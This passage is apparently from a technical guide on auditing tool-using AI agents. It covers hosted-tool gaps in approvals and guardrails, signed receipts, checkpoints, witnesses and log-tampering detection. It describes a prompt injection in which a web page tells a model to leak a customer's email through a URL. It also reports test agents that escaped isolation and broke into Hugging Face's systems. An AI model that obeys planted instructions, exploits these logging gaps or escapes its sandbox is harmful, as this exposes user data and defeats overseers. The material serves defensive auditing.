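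An ordinary login doesn't do this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a service can typically identify which agent is calling, but not which task the call belongs to or what the person behind the agent was willing to delegate. Most databases check an account and its rights, not a signed permission for each query. The contractor would have to put a checking program in front of the database and close the direct connection, which again requires control of the password or the network. The contractor can't add this check to an outside e-mail provider or a bank.

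The contractor can enforce the rule about `rates` more simply by giving the agent a database account that can read the table but not change it. The database then refuses the change whether it comes from the database tool, the shell or a program started by `make`, and nobody has to interpret the query in advance. This works because ordinary database permissions can express the rule. A limit on the total value of refunds in a day, or a rule that depends on what the agent did earlier, usually needs a policy engine.

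OpenAI combines several of these measures for its own use of Codex. It runs Codex in a sandbox, allows expected network destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. It keeps login credentials in the operating system's protected store, which is safer than a text file but weaker than a separate gateway because Codex still uses them on the same machine. The published settings also let Codex connect to other programs on that machine, so a local database would need its own protection. OpenAI doesn't report how often this arrangement has failed.

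When one of these measures stops an action, the adapter usually isn't involved, so the receipts don't include the attempt. If the database rejects a change made from the shell, only the database's own log records the rejection, if it is recorded at all. OpenAI exports the network proxy's decisions together with Codex's tool approvals and results, and its security staff use those logs to investigate alerts from separate software that monitors the machine.

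## What can be recorded of actions the model provider runs itself?

Taking a password away from the agent or confining its programs works for actions that start on a machine the contractor controls. Many agents also use provider-executed tools, which the model's provider runs on its own servers, so their actions bypass the contractor's adapter, gateway and sandbox.

Suppose the agent has to look up a carrier's current prices for a page on delivery costs in the customer's documentation. The contractor turns on the provider's web search. The model writes a query, the provider runs the search, and the contractor's runtime receives an answer after the search has finished.

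Even a read-only search discloses its query to whoever runs the search service. If the model includes the customer's unpublished rates in a query to compare them with the carrier's, the rates leave the contractor's control. According to Google Cloud, when Claude models search the web from its platform, the queries go to a third-party search service. OpenAI describes a deliberate leak in which a web page contains instructions for the model to look up a customer and put the customer's email address in a URL. Fetching that URL discloses the address, even if the lookup tool is read-only.

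### What providers run

| Kind of tool | Examples | What the provider runs |
|---|---|---|
| Web search and page fetching | Anthropic, OpenAI | The search and the download |
| Code execution | Anthropic | Code the model writes, in a container |
| Remote MCP connection | OpenAI, Anthropic | The connection, while the MCP server's owner runs the tool |
| Hosted agent | OpenAI's Agents API, Anthropic's Managed Agents | The agent runtime, and sometimes the machine it works on |

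Anthropic's *Tool reference* separates tools that run on Anthropic's servers from tools that Anthropic defines but the customer's application has to run, such as its Bash tool. Both kinds appear in the same list in a request, so a contractor has to check where each one runs.

Hosted agents leave the contractor with the least control. OpenAI opened a public beta of its version on 10 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026), the company runs the Codex software that calls the model and its tools. The developer chooses whether commands run in OpenAI's sandbox, a partner's or the developer's own. If they run in OpenAI's sandbox, the contractor's application only sends input and receives events.

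### The adapter's last chance

The table compares a database query that the contractor's runtime carries out with a web search that Anthropic carries out.

| Step | Database query | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The runtime sends the conversation and a list of tools | The same, with web search on the list |
| 2 | The model requests a query, and the response ends | The model requests a search, and Anthropic runs it |
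| 3 | The adapter checks the call, and the runtime runs it | Anthropic gives the results to the model, which may search again |
| 4 | The runtime sends the result in a new request | The response arrives with the searches, results and answer |

The adapter can stop the database query in step 3. It can reliably stop the web search only before the runtime sends the request in step 1, when the search query doesn't exist yet. So it can prevent the model from searching at all, but it can't evaluate what the model will search for. Anthropic explains that execution is normally complete by the time the customer sees a record of the tool.

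Sometimes, however, the runtime can see a search request before the search runs. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, as of November 2026, when the model requests a web search and a customer-run tool at the same time, Anthropic holds the search until the runtime returns the other tool's result. A long turn can also pause with a search still waiting. An adapter could look for a search that has no result yet, read the query, and abandon the turn if the query breaks a rule. It can't drop only the search and continue, because the API rejects a continuation that no longer lists the waiting tool. A policy can't depend on these pauses, since the contractor doesn't control when they happen and the model can search again as soon as the turn resumes.

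Approvals are a better place for a check. As of December 2026, OpenAI's API by default requires the developer's approval before it shares data with a remote MCP server. The response contains the tool's name and arguments, and the runtime approves or rejects the call in its next request. The contractor's policy engine could make that decision, much as it would for a local call. Each approval covers one call. But the first example in OpenAI's guide, which searches public documentation, sets `require_approval` to `never`. A contractor who copied that line for a private server would remove the check.

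Anthropic's hosted agents have a similar message, with which the customer can allow or deny a pending call.

### Hooks and guardrails

Codex's hook before a tool call didn't cover web searches in May 2026, and OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, has the same gap. The SDK's tool guardrails are automatic checks that can inspect a call's arguments and block the call, but only if the tool is a function that the developer's own code runs. Hosted tools don't go through these checks, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails* as of March 2026, and the company's May documentation confirms this. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, as of November, still describes tool guardrails as running on the function tools they are attached to.

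The SDK's other guardrails can't check a search query before the provider runs the search. An input guardrail checks the user's request, and by default it runs at the same time as the model, so a tool may already have run by the time the guardrail rejects the request. A developer can make the model wait for the guardrail, but the guardrail still doesn't check the query that the model writes later. An output guardrail checks the final answer, after any search has run.

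Software built on the SDK can have the same limit. *OpenAI Agents agent guard*, September 2026 documentation from the security vendor Arcjet, states that its adapters cover neither hosted tools nor MCP. Hooks that only record may also miss hosted tools. A GitHub user, yvanaquino-alchemy, reported in 2025 that the SDK's start and end hooks did not fire during a hosted search. That is one person's report about an old version, but the behavior is easy to test before relying on such hooks for a log.

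### What the customer can see

If the adapter can't stop a search, the contractor can still record what the provider reports about it.

| Product | What the customer sees | What is missing or uncertain | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic web search | Query, addresses and titles of results, short cited passages, number of searches | Readable text of the results | November 2026 |
| OpenAI web search | Kind of action, usually the query, cited addresses | Some queries; uncited addresses, unless requested | November 2026 |
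| OpenAI remote MCP | Arguments, the server's output, errors | Anything the server did but didn't report | December 2026 |
| OpenAI hosted agent | Events, saved steps, exportable traces, token counts | Whether command output was cut short; some token counts | October 2026 |

According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the API returns the text of search results encrypted, and the runtime has to send it back unchanged to continue the conversation. The API also returns up to 150 characters of each cited passage in readable form. The contractor can hash the encrypted text but can't read it, and an auditor who visits the same address later may find different prices. Anthropic's page-fetching tool can return a page's text in readable form, so a hash of its output is far more useful.

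Newer versions of Anthropic's search let the model write code that runs searches and filters the results. The response normally includes each search. If the developer sets `response_inclusion` to `excluded`, Anthropic removes the searches used by code that has finished running, along with their queries. This shortens responses but saves no tokens, so a contractor who wants records is better off keeping the default.

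The output of OpenAI's web search shows whether the model searched, opened a page or looked for text within one. OpenAI says a search action "usually (but not always)" includes the query. The answer comes with the addresses it cites, but the developer has to request the full list of addresses the model consulted.

OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface provides less information. In a small 2026 test of an older model, Agent Ecosystem Testing found no record of the search call. Asking the model doesn't help much, because it often overstated how many sources it had cited. The tester concluded that the model had skipped the search in two of three runs on a simple factual question, but according to OpenAI's documentation, this interface always searches. Without a record of the call, an outsider has little evidence to determine whether a search took place.

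Hosted agents produce many more records, which are easy to misread. In OpenAI's event stream, `idle` means that the agent is ready for more input. OpenAI's *Session webhooks* warns that the last turn may still have failed, and that even a completed turn can contain failed tool calls. A program that signed a success receipt for every `idle` event would therefore sign false statements. Token counts can be empty or change later, and OpenAI's *Observability and usage* notes that missing usage doesn't mean zero usage.

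### Four classes of approval

Zexun Wang's labels `pre_execution_gate` and `observe_only` show whether an approval could have stopped an action. They are two of a set of four. The examples apply the definitions to the products above.

| Class | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `pre_execution_gate` | The operator's system, or a control attached to it, could pause the action before any effect | The contractor's policy engine answers OpenAI's request to approve an MCP call |
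| `delegated_runtime_control` | Another control near the runtime enforced the decision | Anthropic's server denies a hosted agent's call |
| `runtime_controlled` | The runtime finished the action without a firm review beforehand | A command runs in OpenAI's sandbox with no approval step |
| `observe_only` | The evidence arrived after the action ran or the agent gave up | A response reports a web search |

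Anthropic's *Events* shows why delegated control needs its own class. The server can evaluate each tool call a hosted agent makes and allow it, deny it or ask the customer. If the server decides, a check precedes the action, but the contractor doesn't run that check, and it may not apply the contractor's rules.

The last two classes overlap for an ordinary web search, which the provider runs without a review and reports afterwards. Either label would be accurate, since neither implies prior approval, but `observe_only` also indicates that the record was made after the search ran.

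Zexun Wang tested what the labels contribute by removing them from the system's decisions. Routing accuracy fell from 100% to about 92% on the 96 test cases, and the share of cases sent for human review rose from 29.2% to 37.5%. The cases aren't public, so this is weak evidence that the labels would help elsewhere. The labels also depend on the operator's honesty, because the operator could write `pre_execution_gate` on anything.

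### An honest receipt for a hosted search

The contractor can sign two receipts for a hosted search. The first comes before the runtime sends the request, and it records a real decision: the policy engine allowed a request that lets the model search, at most five times and only on the carrier's website. The second records the provider's report. Its content could look like this, with the hashes and identifier shortened:

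```
{
  "type": "provider_report",
  "tool_name": "web_search",
  "executed_by": "model_provider",
  "approval_class": "observe_only",
  "request_receipt": "sha256:4be7...",
  "provider_call_id": "srvtoolu_01A2...",
  "reported_query": "parcel prices 5 kg",
  "report_digest": "sha256:c09d...",
  "received_at": "2026-11-23T14:02:11Z",
  "previousReceiptHash": "sha256:91d0..."
}
```

The record has no verdict, because nobody on the contractor's side judged this query. Farley's decision receipt requires a verdict, so it can't be used here, but Sahu's format could hold these fields in `params`. `request_receipt` is the hash of the first receipt, so a reader can find the limits the contractor did approve. `report_digest` is the hash of the provider's report, which the contractor has to keep. The recorded time is when the response arrived, a little after the search ran. If the query contained a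 name or an unpublished price, a salted hash should replace it.

The receipt shows only that the contractor says Anthropic reported this search. The customer must still trust Anthropic to have reported it correctly and the contractor to have copied the report faithfully. If, before signing, the contractor added `"decision": "allow"` and set the time a few seconds earlier, the false receipt would pass the same checks.

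If Anthropic delays a search until a customer-run tool finishes, the search request and its result arrive in separate responses, and the second doesn't repeat the query. The program that writes the receipts has to match them by their shared identifier. Until the result arrives, the accurate status is "pending", which Zexun Wang's design distinguishes from a completed action and from one that never ran.

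### Hidden reasoning is a different gap

Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and the provider may show the customer little of it. OpenAI's usage records for hosted agents, for instance, include a count of reasoning tokens, the small pieces of text the model produces while it reasons. A customer might object that any log without that text is incomplete.

Whether a log is complete depends on what it should cover. Suppose the model considers deleting the old price list, decides against it and updates the delivery page. The edit is the only action, and one receipt covers it completely, since the thought about the price list changed nothing outside the model. A search that the response leaves out is also an action, because the query reached a search service. Without that search, the log would be incomplete even if it contained every word of the model's reasoning.

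Hosted tools make a model's actions easy to confuse with its reasoning, because the provider runs searches and code in the middle of the same response. Code that the model writes to filter search results belongs in the log, although it may look like reasoning, because a computer executes it and it can start further searches.

A model's reasoning can still help an investigator understand why the agent made an edit, though the reasons it gives may not be what caused the action. Zexun Wang's design records assumptions, such as "the carrier's prices are current", in a separate step before the action is complete. The runtime can state these assumptions in a receipt without revealing the model's private reasoning, and someone can check them later.

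### The contractor's options

| Option | What the contractor gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Turn hosted tools off | No provider-run actions to account for | The agent can't look things up |
| Run the tools locally | A check before each call, and the full result | Software to build and maintain |
| Use the provider's limits and approvals | Some control with little work | Coarse rules, and delays for approvals |
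| Import the provider's logs | A second record to compare | The provider has to store the data |
| Ask for provider-signed receipts | Evidence the contractor can't forge | The provider has to create them |

Turning a tool off takes care because the defaults differ between providers. In OpenAI's hosted agents, as of September 2026, web search is off unless the developer lists it, and a request in the prompt doesn't turn it on, according to OpenAI's *Web search*. In Anthropic's Managed Agents, as of November, web search is on by default. A contractor who calls a model directly could put a gateway in front of the provider's API and reject any request that lists a hosted tool.

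To run the search locally, the contractor gives the model an ordinary function called `search` and has the runtime send the query to a search service. The adapter can then check each query, and a receipt can contain a hash of the readable results. The contractor avoids Anthropic's fee of $10 per 1,000 searches but has to pay for another service, and each search needs another request to the model.

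For MCP, the contractor can keep OpenAI's hosted connection but run the server on its own machine, where its policy engine can check each call. OpenAI offers a tunnel for servers that aren't on the public internet. A hosted agent can also work in the contractor's own sandbox, where the contractor's limits apply to its shell commands. OpenAI's built-in web search still runs outside the contractor's systems.

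The easiest option is to use the provider's own limits. Both companies let developers restrict searches to certain websites. Anthropic also lets them cap the number of searches, and OpenAI lets them search saved pages instead of the live internet. On AWS, Amazon's cloud service, an account permission controls whether OpenAI's models can reach the live web. None of these settings restricts what a query contains, so a search limited to the carrier's website could still include the customer's unpublished rates.

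Some limits fail without an error. Anthropic's page-fetching tool compares only the domain, so an entry that includes a path never matches. If the contractor blocks `example.com/private`, the model can still fetch pages from that folder. The same mistake in a list of allowed sites would only block a legitimate page. OpenAI's older search tool, `web_search_preview`, ignores the setting for saved pages and uses the live internet. Anthropic's cap on searches doesn't count those that the model's filtering code ran in earlier requests of the same turn.

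Approvals, where available, are more precise because the contractor can set them for each tool. One OpenAI example lets two documentation tools run without approval but requires it before the agent fetches an arbitrary URL. The agent has to wait for each approval, and the delay is negligible if a program answers but long if a person does.

Imported logs give the contractor a second copy of what the provider reported. OpenAI keeps the data sent to MCP servers for 30 days if the developer has turned storage on, and the contractor can export traces of hosted agents. Comparing these with the receipts can reveal a record that the contractor lost or changed, but not an action that the provider failed to log, since both copies come from the provider. The 30-day log doesn't exist for customers with zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep their data. A contractor who promised the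 customer that arrangement must save the provider's reports as they arrive.

OpenAI already signs one kind of record: its webhooks, the messages that notify the contractor's server when a hosted agent's session changes state. As of September 2026, they report that a session has started, failed or needs a function result, but those that request a function result leave out the call's identifier and arguments. The contractor checks the signature with a signing secret, so a webhook is no more use to the customer than an HMAC receipt. To settle a dispute about a search, the customer would need the query, the time and a hash of the results, all signed so that the customer can check them with OpenAI's public key.

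## How can anyone tell that receipts are missing?

Suppose the contractor hands over a log of 600 receipts at the end of the month, and all of them pass the signature and link checks. The agent may still have made more than 600 calls. Receipts can be missing for several reasons.

| What happened | Example | Does a hash chain alone reveal it? | What else can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody wrote the record | The agent changed a rate through the shell, outside the adapter | No | The database's own log |
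| Somebody cut records off the end | Receipts 551 to 600 are gone | No | An outside record of the log's length |
| The contractor rebuilt the chain | Receipt 300 is gone, and the contractor linked and signed all the later ones again | No | An outside copy of an earlier hash |
| Two readers got different versions | One customer's copy includes the edit, and another's doesn't | No | Comparing the two copies |
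| The contractor withheld records | The customer asks for every call that touched `billing` and gets 11 of 12 | Only within an unbroken stretch of the log | The whole log, or proofs tied to entry numbers |

A hash chain alone reveals that a receipt was removed from the middle of the log if whoever removed it can't re-sign the later ones. It also reveals a withheld receipt if the customer asked for an unbroken range, such as entries 201 to 400. But the twelve receipts that mention `billing` are probably scattered through the log, so there are no links between them to check. *Notarized Agents* likewise treats whether a search is complete and whether a particular record is in the log as separate questions.

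To detect most of the other cases, somebody other than the contractor has to hold part of the evidence before a dispute starts.

### Checkpoints at 200 and 400

The simplest outside evidence is a checkpoint, which contains the log's length at one moment and a hash that depends on all its entries at that moment. A CATP checkpoint can fit in under 200 bytes, however long the log is. To test what checkpoints add, Zhou built a log of 600 entries and kept separate checkpoints from when it had 200 and 400.

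| Log shown to the auditor | CATP's local check | Check against the 400-entry checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| All 600 entries | Accepts | Accepts |
| The first 550 | Accepts | Accepts |
| The first 350 | Accepts | Rejects |
| All 600, with entry 100 altered | Rejects | Rejects |

Suppose a checkpoint contains the hash of a log's first 400 entries, and the log later grows to 600. An auditor who receives only 550 entries recomputes the hash of the first 400, and it matches. The checkpoint doesn't cover later entries, so the auditor can't tell that 50 are missing. If the auditor receives only 350 entries, some must be missing, because the checkpoint covers 400.

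Zhou altered entry 100 without repairing the links. If the contractor had rebuilt the chain from there, only the checkpoint would have exposed the change.

The size of the blind interval follows from three numbers. Let *n* be the number of entries actually written, *c* the length recorded in the latest checkpoint that an outsider holds, and *m* the number of entries the contractor shows. Cutting the end off the log passes both checks when

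c ≤ m < n

so the contractor can hide up to *n* − *c* of the newest entries. In Zhou's test, that is 600 − 400 = 200 entries, from 401 to 600.

If the contractor publishes a checkpoint every *T* entries and each one arrives, the blind interval never exceeds *T*. It drops to zero when a checkpoint arrives, then grows by one with each new entry. The blind interval in Zhou's log was at its longest because the checkpoint for 600 was due but nobody had made it.

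If a publication fails, *n* keeps growing while *c* stays the same. If the 400-entry checkpoint had never reached the auditor, *c* would have been 200, the blind interval would have been 400 entries, and the cut to 350 would have gone undetected. After *k* failures in a row, the interval can reach (*k* + 1)*T*.

CATP doesn't block calls when publication fails, because otherwise an outage at an outside service would stop the agent. As a result, a contractor can widen the blind interval by disconnecting the publisher. The released version of CATP doesn't publish checkpoints unless the operator adds a program that sends them somewhere.

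Two hundred entries may cover ten minutes of busy work or a quiet month, so the customer should agree on a maximum time between checkpoints as well as a maximum number of entries. If the contractor has to send a checkpoint every hour, even when the log hasn't changed, the customer can notice a missing one within the hour and ask why.

### Keys that the machine erases

If the contractor's machine signs entries with an ordinary key, an intruder who breaks into the machine can rewrite every entry that no checkpoint covers yet. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee addressed this in *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs* (1997) with keys that change over time.

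In a simple version, the logging program starts with a secret key *k₀*, and a trusted party elsewhere keeps a copy. For each record, the program computes a tag and then the next key:

tagᵢ = HMAC(kᵢ, recordᵢ)

kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ)

It then erases *kᵢ*. An intruder who arrives when the current key is *k₅₀₀* can compute later keys but not earlier ones, because reversing the hash function is infeasible. The intruder therefore can't change record 480 and give it a valid tag. The trusted party can check every record by computing the keys from *k₀*.

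The intruder can still delete the records from 480 onward. The remaining tags are all valid, but the intruder can't add anything after record 479, because the next record would need *k₄₈₀*. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), combine changing keys with a hash chain and a closing record. If the closing record is missing, an investigator knows to look further, because either the end of the log was lost or the machine crashed.

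None of this makes the records written after the break-in trustworthy. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) accept the same limit for their own system in *Agent Flight Recorder*, a preprint on audit logs for agents.

Forward-secure logging protects the contractor against an intruder or an agent that gains control of the machine. It gives the customer little protection against the contractor, who can keep a copy of *k₀* instead of erasing it and compute every later key. Having the customer choose *k₀* doesn't help, because the contractor's machine has to receive it. To protect the customer, the keys would have to stay inside hardware that the contractor can't read.

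### Proving that one log extends another

Suppose the customer holds the 400-entry checkpoint and receives a new one for 600 entries. With a hash chain, the customer needs data from each of the 200 new entries to check that the new log continues the old one. That is manageable for one contractor, but not for an outside party that follows thousands of logs with millions of entries.

Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), arrange the entries in a tree of hashes, so that the proof stays short. The tree is similar to the one Farley uses to hide fields, but here each bottom hash represents a whole log entry. With four entries whose hashes are *h₁* to *h₄*, and leaving out the labels that distinguish entries from pairs, the root is

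root₄ = H(H(h₁ ∥ h₂) ∥ H(h₃ ∥ h₄))

After two more entries, it is

root₆ = H(root₄ ∥ H(h₅ ∥ h₆))

A customer who has *root₄* needs only *root₆* and the combined hash of *h₅* and *h₆*. The customer hashes *root₄* together with that combined hash and compares the result with *root₆*. If they match, the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order. If the contractor had removed the third entry, the new tree wouldn't contain *root₄*, and the contractor couldn't find a hash that made the comparison succeed.

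Other lengths need a few more hashes. For a million entries, a proof takes about twenty, which is well under a kilobyte.

A similar proof shows that a particular receipt is in the tree. If the customer received a receipt on the day of the edit, the contractor must either prove that it is still in the log or admit that it isn't. Entry numbers also reveal when a receipt is withheld, because the contractor can't claim that a 600-entry log never had an entry 300. However, the customer still can't tell from the root whether a search for `billing` returned every match.

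Certificate Transparency, introduced in 2013 for the certificates that identify websites to browsers, uses such trees on a large scale. Instead of adding a certificate immediately, its logs can return a signed promise to add it within a stated time, so the system has a blind interval too. If the log's operator breaks the promise, whoever holds it can prove that.

### Two customers, two histories

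A contractor with two customers could keep two trees, only one of which includes the embarrassing edit. If each tree grew correctly from month to month, both customers would receive valid proofs, and neither would notice anything unless they compared roots.

A witness makes that comparison for them. Each time the log grows, the contractor sends the witness a new checkpoint and a proof that it extends the last one. The witness signs the checkpoint if the proof is valid, and customers accept only checkpoints the witness has signed. An honest witness won't sign two conflicting histories of the same log. *Notarized Agents* traces the idea to CoSi, a 2016 protocol in which a diverse group of witnesses checks and signs a statement before anyone relies on it.

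Using several witnesses protects against a dishonest one. If there are *w* witnesses and customers require *s* signatures on each checkpoint, two conflicting checkpoints need 2*s* signatures, so at least 2*s* − *w* witnesses must have signed both. With five witnesses and four required signatures, the contractor would need three dishonest witnesses to show two customers different histories. If one company runs all five witnesses, that company alone could sign both histories.

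The contractor can't usefully be the witness, because a witness that the vendor runs proves nothing to the customer, as Help Net Security notes in its report on halo-record. In halo-record, the witness stores only the number of records and the latest hash. It can therefore detect a shortened log, but with an ordinary hash chain it can't check that a longer log extends the old one unless it receives data from every new record.

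Witnesses see roots and proofs but not the agent's work. If the contractor leaves an action out of the log before the next checkpoint, the log will still be consistent, and the witnesses will sign it.

An IETF working group called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is standardizing how to register signed statements in such logs. In its architecture, a transparency service adds a signed statement to a log and returns a proof of registration, which SCITT calls a receipt. A product with "SCITT receipts" may therefore offer evidence that somebody registered a record rather than evidence of what the agent did. Zhou points out that registration doesn't show that a runtime enforced the decision in the record.

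Zhou's September 2026 preprint cites version 21 of the SCITT architecture, a 2025 working-group draft, as work in progress. In May 2026, *Notarized Agents* found no working-group draft that applied SCITT to agents' tool calls. Munoz's Permit profile does apply it to them, but it is an individual draft.

### Publishing checkpoints on a blockchain

Instead of choosing a witness, the contractor can publish checkpoints on a public blockchain, a shared log that many separate computers maintain. Agent Flight Recorder does this. It groups events into batches, often of 100, builds a tree for each batch and links its root to the previous one:

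Rₜ = H(Mₜ ∥ Rₜ₋₁)

Here *Mₜ* is the root of the tree for batch *t*. Only *Rₜ* and a reference to the previous value go onto the blockchain, so the agent's data stays private. If somebody removes a whole batch, the next value no longer matches the one before it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 made-up events at ten positions, including the last two, and measured how often each version of the system detected the tampering.

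| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and trees | Chain, trees and blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Create a second history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed a change only when the last event was edited or deleted. The trees caught both, but the 10,000 events divided evenly into batches of 100, so the last event was in a finished batch. The trees wouldn't have protected an event in an unfinished batch. The tests for edits and deletions also gave the verifier intact tree roots to compare with. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that after a break-in, detecting a shortened log requires copies kept on another machine.

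The last row is more relevant to a dishonest contractor. Each history was consistent on its own, so only the values already on the blockchain exposed the second one.

Publishing more often shortens the blind interval but costs more. The estimates below are for 100,000 events at one per second. "Layer 2" is a cheaper network that relies on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, for its final records.

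| Events per batch | Time between checkpoints | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work for each publication on a test network but assumed the price of that work, so actual costs will vary. Any outage lengthens the interval, as it does for CATP. An operator can also delay a checkpoint on purpose, and only someone watching the schedule will notice.

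Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that, of the options they compared, only a blockchain doesn't require the parties to agree in advance on whose infrastructure to trust. The customer still has to know which blockchain account belongs to the contractor's log, or the contractor could run two accounts and show each customer a different one. They therefore have operators publish the account's identity separately, for example in a signed document. They accept that an ordinary transparency log or time-stamping service may be cheaper and simpler for parties who have already agreed on an auditor.

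The blockchain keeps only hashes, so if the contractor loses the events or refuses to produce them, the customer can show that a log existed but not what it contained. If the contractor leaves an event out before the batch is finished, the published value still matches the incomplete batch.

### Six calls without receipts

An action that never produced a receipt can be found only in somebody else's records. Suppose the customer's database logs 1,000 queries in a month under the agent's account, and the customer compares them with the contractor's receipts. If 994 queries match, the other six have no matching receipt.

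The comparison works best if the runtime sends each receipt's identifier with the query and the database stores it. Otherwise, the customer has to match queries to receipts by time and a hash of the query text, which is unreliable when the agent sends the same query twice in a second. Comparing only the totals isn't enough, because 1,000 queries and 1,000 receipts could include six queries without receipts and six receipts without queries.

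| What an unmatched query could be | What the customer can look for |
|---|---|
| A call that bypassed the adapter | A script or shell command on the agent's machine that has the password |
| Somebody else using the agent's account | An unfamiliar network address, or a time when the agent wasn't running |
| A call whose receipt the contractor deleted or withheld | A missing entry number, or a checkpoint that doesn't match |
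| An automatic retry | Two identical queries close together, with one receipt |
| One of several queries from a single tool call | A burst of queries around one receipt |
| A call near the start or end of the month | A receipt in the neighboring month, because the clocks differ |
| A matching error | A receipt for the same query with different spacing |

The six may have different explanations. For example, three might be retries, and two might have receipts dated just after midnight on the first of the next month. The sixth might be a query that changed a row in `rates` at 03:10 and has no receipt that anyone can find. The whole dispute may be about that one query, even with a match rate of 99.4%.

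The customer should also look for receipts with no matching query. A denied call shouldn't have reached the database, so its receipt should have no match. If an allowed call has no match, it may have failed before reaching the database, or the contractor may have invented it.

This comparison covers only one account on one service. It can't reveal a query made under another account, a message sent through an e-mail provider or an edit to `rates.csv` on the contractor's laptop. It also misses any query that the database didn't log, and many databases don't log every read by default. If a query is missing from both logs, they can still match. The customer also gains little if the contractor administers the database and can edit its log.

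### The Hugging Face logs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigation shows how hard it is to tell whether a record is complete.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an analysis of the "full attacker action log", with more than 17,000 recorded events. Eleven days later, the company published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), more cautiously describes about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July that Hugging Face was "able to recover". The company reconstructed them from a partial set of logs retrieved from an outside machine that the agents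 had used as a base.

The accompanying replay, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the number of actions investigators recovered as 17,613, so the true total could be higher. The timeline's summary doesn't identify the missing logs or estimate how many actions they contained. Hugging Face also compared the recovered actions with its own platform's logs, which could help confirm what happened on the platform but not what the agents did elsewhere.

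OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes activity well beyond that one machine. Agents in several test runs used other outside services, and related activity on OpenAI's own systems began in May and continued after the intrusion. The research organization METR (2026) reviewed the agents' behavior independently, but OpenAI set the review period, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts METR examined date from 7 July or later.

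Comparing separate records helped identify the source. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files it had preserved from an outside storage account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. While investigating, it had also found the same storage account and the address of an OpenAI server.

A hash-linked log on the agents' base machine would have been weak evidence, because the agents had full control of the machine and could have rewritten the log. If an outside party had regularly received checkpoints of the log, investigators could at least have compared the number of entries at the last checkpoint with the number they recovered.

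## Whose signature should an outside party rely on?

Checkpoints and witnesses make it hard for the contractor to rewrite old receipts, but the contractor still writes each receipt. Other parties to an action can also sign a record of it.

Suppose the customer lets the contractor's agent pay translators through a payment service, with a limit of 1,000 euros per invoice. A translator bills 900 euros, and 9,000 euros leave the customer's account. The contractor says the agent asked for 900 and the service added a zero. The service says it received a request for 9,000.

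The customer should rely first on the payment service for the amount, because the service received the request and is independent of the contractor. But the service may be covering up its own mistake, and it has no information about the 1,000-euro limit. Evidence about the policy check has to come from the contractor's side, and its value depends on who controls the signing key.

| Signer | What it can observe | Who could falsify the receipt | What a stolen key allows |
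|---|---|---|---|
| Agent or its runtime | The request it sends and the reply it gets | The contractor, or an intruder in the runtime | Forged receipts for any payment, with any date |
| Separate gateway run by the contractor | The request, the verdict and the reply | The contractor, or an intruder in the gateway | The same |
| Two parties jointly | Whatever each party checks before signing | Both together, or one party that controls both keys | Half a receipt, until the thief gets the other signature |
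| Payment service | The request as it arrived, and what the service did | The service, alone or with the contractor | Forged receipts from that service, until it revokes the key |
| Gateway in attested hardware | The code and policy it loaded, the requests and the verdicts | Somebody who breaks the hardware or exploits the code | With the chip's key, false reports about which software ran |

A receipt is more convincing when it counts against the party that signed it. If the contractor's runtime signed a request for 9,000 euros, the receipt seriously undermines the contractor's account. If it signed a request for 900, the customer learns little, because the contractor could have created that receipt after the complaint.

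In most existing formats, the side that operates the agent signs the receipts. *Notarized Agents*, a May 2026 preprint by Juan Figuera, compares seven of these formats with his own protocol, Sello. In six, the signature normally comes from the agent, its platform or a gateway on the operator's side. The seventh, Signet, also lets the server that receives a tool call sign its response with its own key. Figuera doesn't credit Signet with receiver signing in his comparison table, so Sello is less unusual in this respect than it appears there.

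Moving the signing key from the runtime to a separate gateway helps the contractor. If a planted instruction takes over the agent, the agent can't sign false receipts unless it can reach the gateway's key. The customer gains much less because the contractor administers the gateway.

### Two signatures on one record

AgentBound, the framework that applies the strictest of three verdicts, puts two signatures on each receipt. According to Kaul and colleagues, the agent signs the receipt first. AgentBound's policy engine then signs the receipt, the agent's signature and the final verdict together:

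s₁ = Sign(agent's key, receipt)

s₂ = Sign(engine's key, receipt ∥ s₁ ∥ verdict)

The order matters because the engine signs second and its signature covers the agent's. Nobody can later attach the agent's signature to a different verdict without invalidating the engine's signature. Someone who steals only the agent's key can't complete a receipt, and the agent can't easily disown a request for 9,000 euros that it signed.

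Both signatures are made before the payment, and neither comes from the payment service. If the contractor holds both keys, it can produce both signatures for a request the agent never made. Kaul and colleagues assume that the engine's key stays safe and that the receipts go into storage nobody can rewrite, so the second signature depends on the conditions the customer doubts.

XAIP, another proposal, invites the party that delegated the work to sign. xkumakichi (2026), in *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)*, an individual Internet-Draft, calls this party the caller. In the payment case, the caller could be the customer:

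1. The agent calls the payment service and gets a reply.
2. The agent writes a record with the tool's name, hashes of the input and result, a success flag, the duration and the time.
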